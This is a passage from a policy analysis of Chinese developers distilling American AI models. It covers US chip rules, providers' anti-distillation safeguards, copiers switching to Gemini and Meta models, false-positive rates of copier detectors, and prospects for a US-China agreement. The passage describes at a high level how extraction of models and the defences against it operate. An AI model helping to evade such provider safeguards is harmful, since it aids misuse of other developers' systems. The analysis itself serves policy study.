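The rule is also a poor punishment for copying, because it applies to Chinese companies whether they copy or not, so a developer that gives up distillation gets no chips in return. Just Security calls for each sanction to come with clear conditions for lifting it. One way to do that would be to license chip sales to companies that stop distilling.

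### The first signs of an effect

In late November Reuters reported, in an article carried by The Business Times, that the restrictions were slowing two Chinese developers. The report relies on anonymous people familiar with the companies. It covers both the providers' safeguards against distillation and the chip rule, which are supported by very different evidence.

| Company | Safeguards against distillation | Chip rule |
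|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Partly to blame for GLM-5.5 missing its November release | Could push the release into early 2027 or later |
| Moonshot | Have slowed its work | Could double the time between major models to a year or more, if it loses all computing abroad |

Only the safeguards had already had an effect when the article came out. The chip rule had taken effect a week earlier, too late to explain much of the delay to a model planned for that month. The effects attributed to the rule are forecasts, and Moonshot's forecast assumes a complete loss of access, which the rule may not cause.

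Some early signs suggest that the rule matters. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres have been approaching American clients to replace Chinese demand, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip has fallen 7% since the end of October. An oversupply of chips could also be lowering rents.

The evidence on the safeguards is also thin. Companies often miss release dates, and it is less embarrassing for them to blame Washington or Anthropic than their own engineers. About four days before the report appeared, Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size. If so, the company was still making progress.

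The coming year may help show whether the chip rule or the safeguards matter more. Moonshot trains on rented chips abroad and has been looking for capacity in Europe, while Z.ai has partly opened its own data centre with Chinese chips. If the chip rule matters more, Moonshot should slow down much more than Z.ai. If the safeguards matter more, both should slow down, especially in the skills they had been copying.

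The Information's *Google’s Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down* reports that many Chinese companies switched to distilling Google's models after Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences. Constantin adds that Moonshot has turned to Meta's models as well as Google's.

This displacement suggests that the defences work, since copiers would otherwise have no reason to switch, but it also limits what the defences achieve. Suppose a copier saves $200 million by distilling Claude, and could instead save $160 million by distilling Gemini, minus $10 million in switching costs. Blocking it from Claude then costs it $50 million. If Google blocked it too and no substitute were left, it would lose the whole $200 million. Each company's defences are worth more when its competitors also have defences, which is a good argument for sharing warnings, though the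 companies' lawyers discourage it.

### What protection costs other people

Because few customers are copiers, even an accurate detector can flag more honest customers than copiers. A provider might have 10 million accounts, 25,000 of which belong to copiers. A detector that finds 90% of the copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 22,500 copiers and nearly 100,000 honest customers. Cutting the rate of wrongful flags to 0.1% would still leave about 10,000 honest customers flagged, or roughly three in every ten flagged accounts.

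Toner warned the Senate that strict measures would obstruct normal business use. If a company mistakes a legitimate customer for a copier, sending that customer altered answers could do more harm than a ban. The customer would notice a ban and could complain, but might unknowingly put degraded code into a hospital's software. Academic researchers are also likely to look like copiers because they often distil models for legitimate study.

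Secrecy has drawbacks for the public. Toner argues that companies must not use the fear of theft as an excuse to withhold information about risks. She says outsiders need to know the results of safety tests, the goals a company trains its models to pursue, its reasons for thinking its precautions are sufficient, and how far AI is automating its own research. Little of this would help a competitor build a model. A company can show any information that might help to the government or to an auditor on its own premises.

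METR's work at Anthropic shows that auditors can get this kind of access, but also that it has limits. Anthropic held back so much of the evidence that the public has to trust METR's judgement about how fast the company is moving, though that is better than trusting the company's own.

Sanctions could also provoke retaliation, which China's commerce ministry has already threatened. American AI developers sell little in China, so China could do far more harm by restricting rare earths, which would hurt carmakers and weapons factories that have nothing to do with AI. Accepting that damage to save Anthropic some revenue would be bad for the United States, but it might be worthwhile to keep a dangerous capability out of the Chinese military.

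### Whether an agreement could hold

The two governments could try to repeat the 2015 bargain, building on their talks in Chengdu in July. China would keep a promise to stop unauthorised distillation only if it expected to lose more than it gained by cheating.

Suppose distillation is worth $200 million a year to a country's developers, and an agreement that gives them licensed access to chips is worth $1 billion a year. If one proven violation ends the agreement for a year, cheating pays whenever the chance of exposure is below 20%. Accepting weaker evidence would raise that chance, but it would also make false accusations more likely. If there is a 20% risk each year that one side wrongly accuses the other and walks away, an agreement that both sides keep perfectly has only a 33% chance of surviving five years.

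Attribution is harder than it was in 2015. FireEye and its competitors investigated break-ins at many companies and could compare their findings, but the evidence of distillation is in the private logs of a few American developers, who compete with the accused. The 2015 agreement also required governments not to conduct or "knowingly support" theft. Most distillers are companies, and Beijing can say it did not know what they were doing.

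A narrower agreement might avoid some of these problems. Each government could promise to shut down resellers of false accounts when the other identifies them and provides evidence. Either side could easily check whether a reseller was still in business a month later, and neither would have to prove what a company did with the answers or what officials knew about it.

A promise not to steal model weights would be much weaker, because the thief needs to succeed only once, the victim may never notice, and a thief who returns the file can't prove that it kept no copy.
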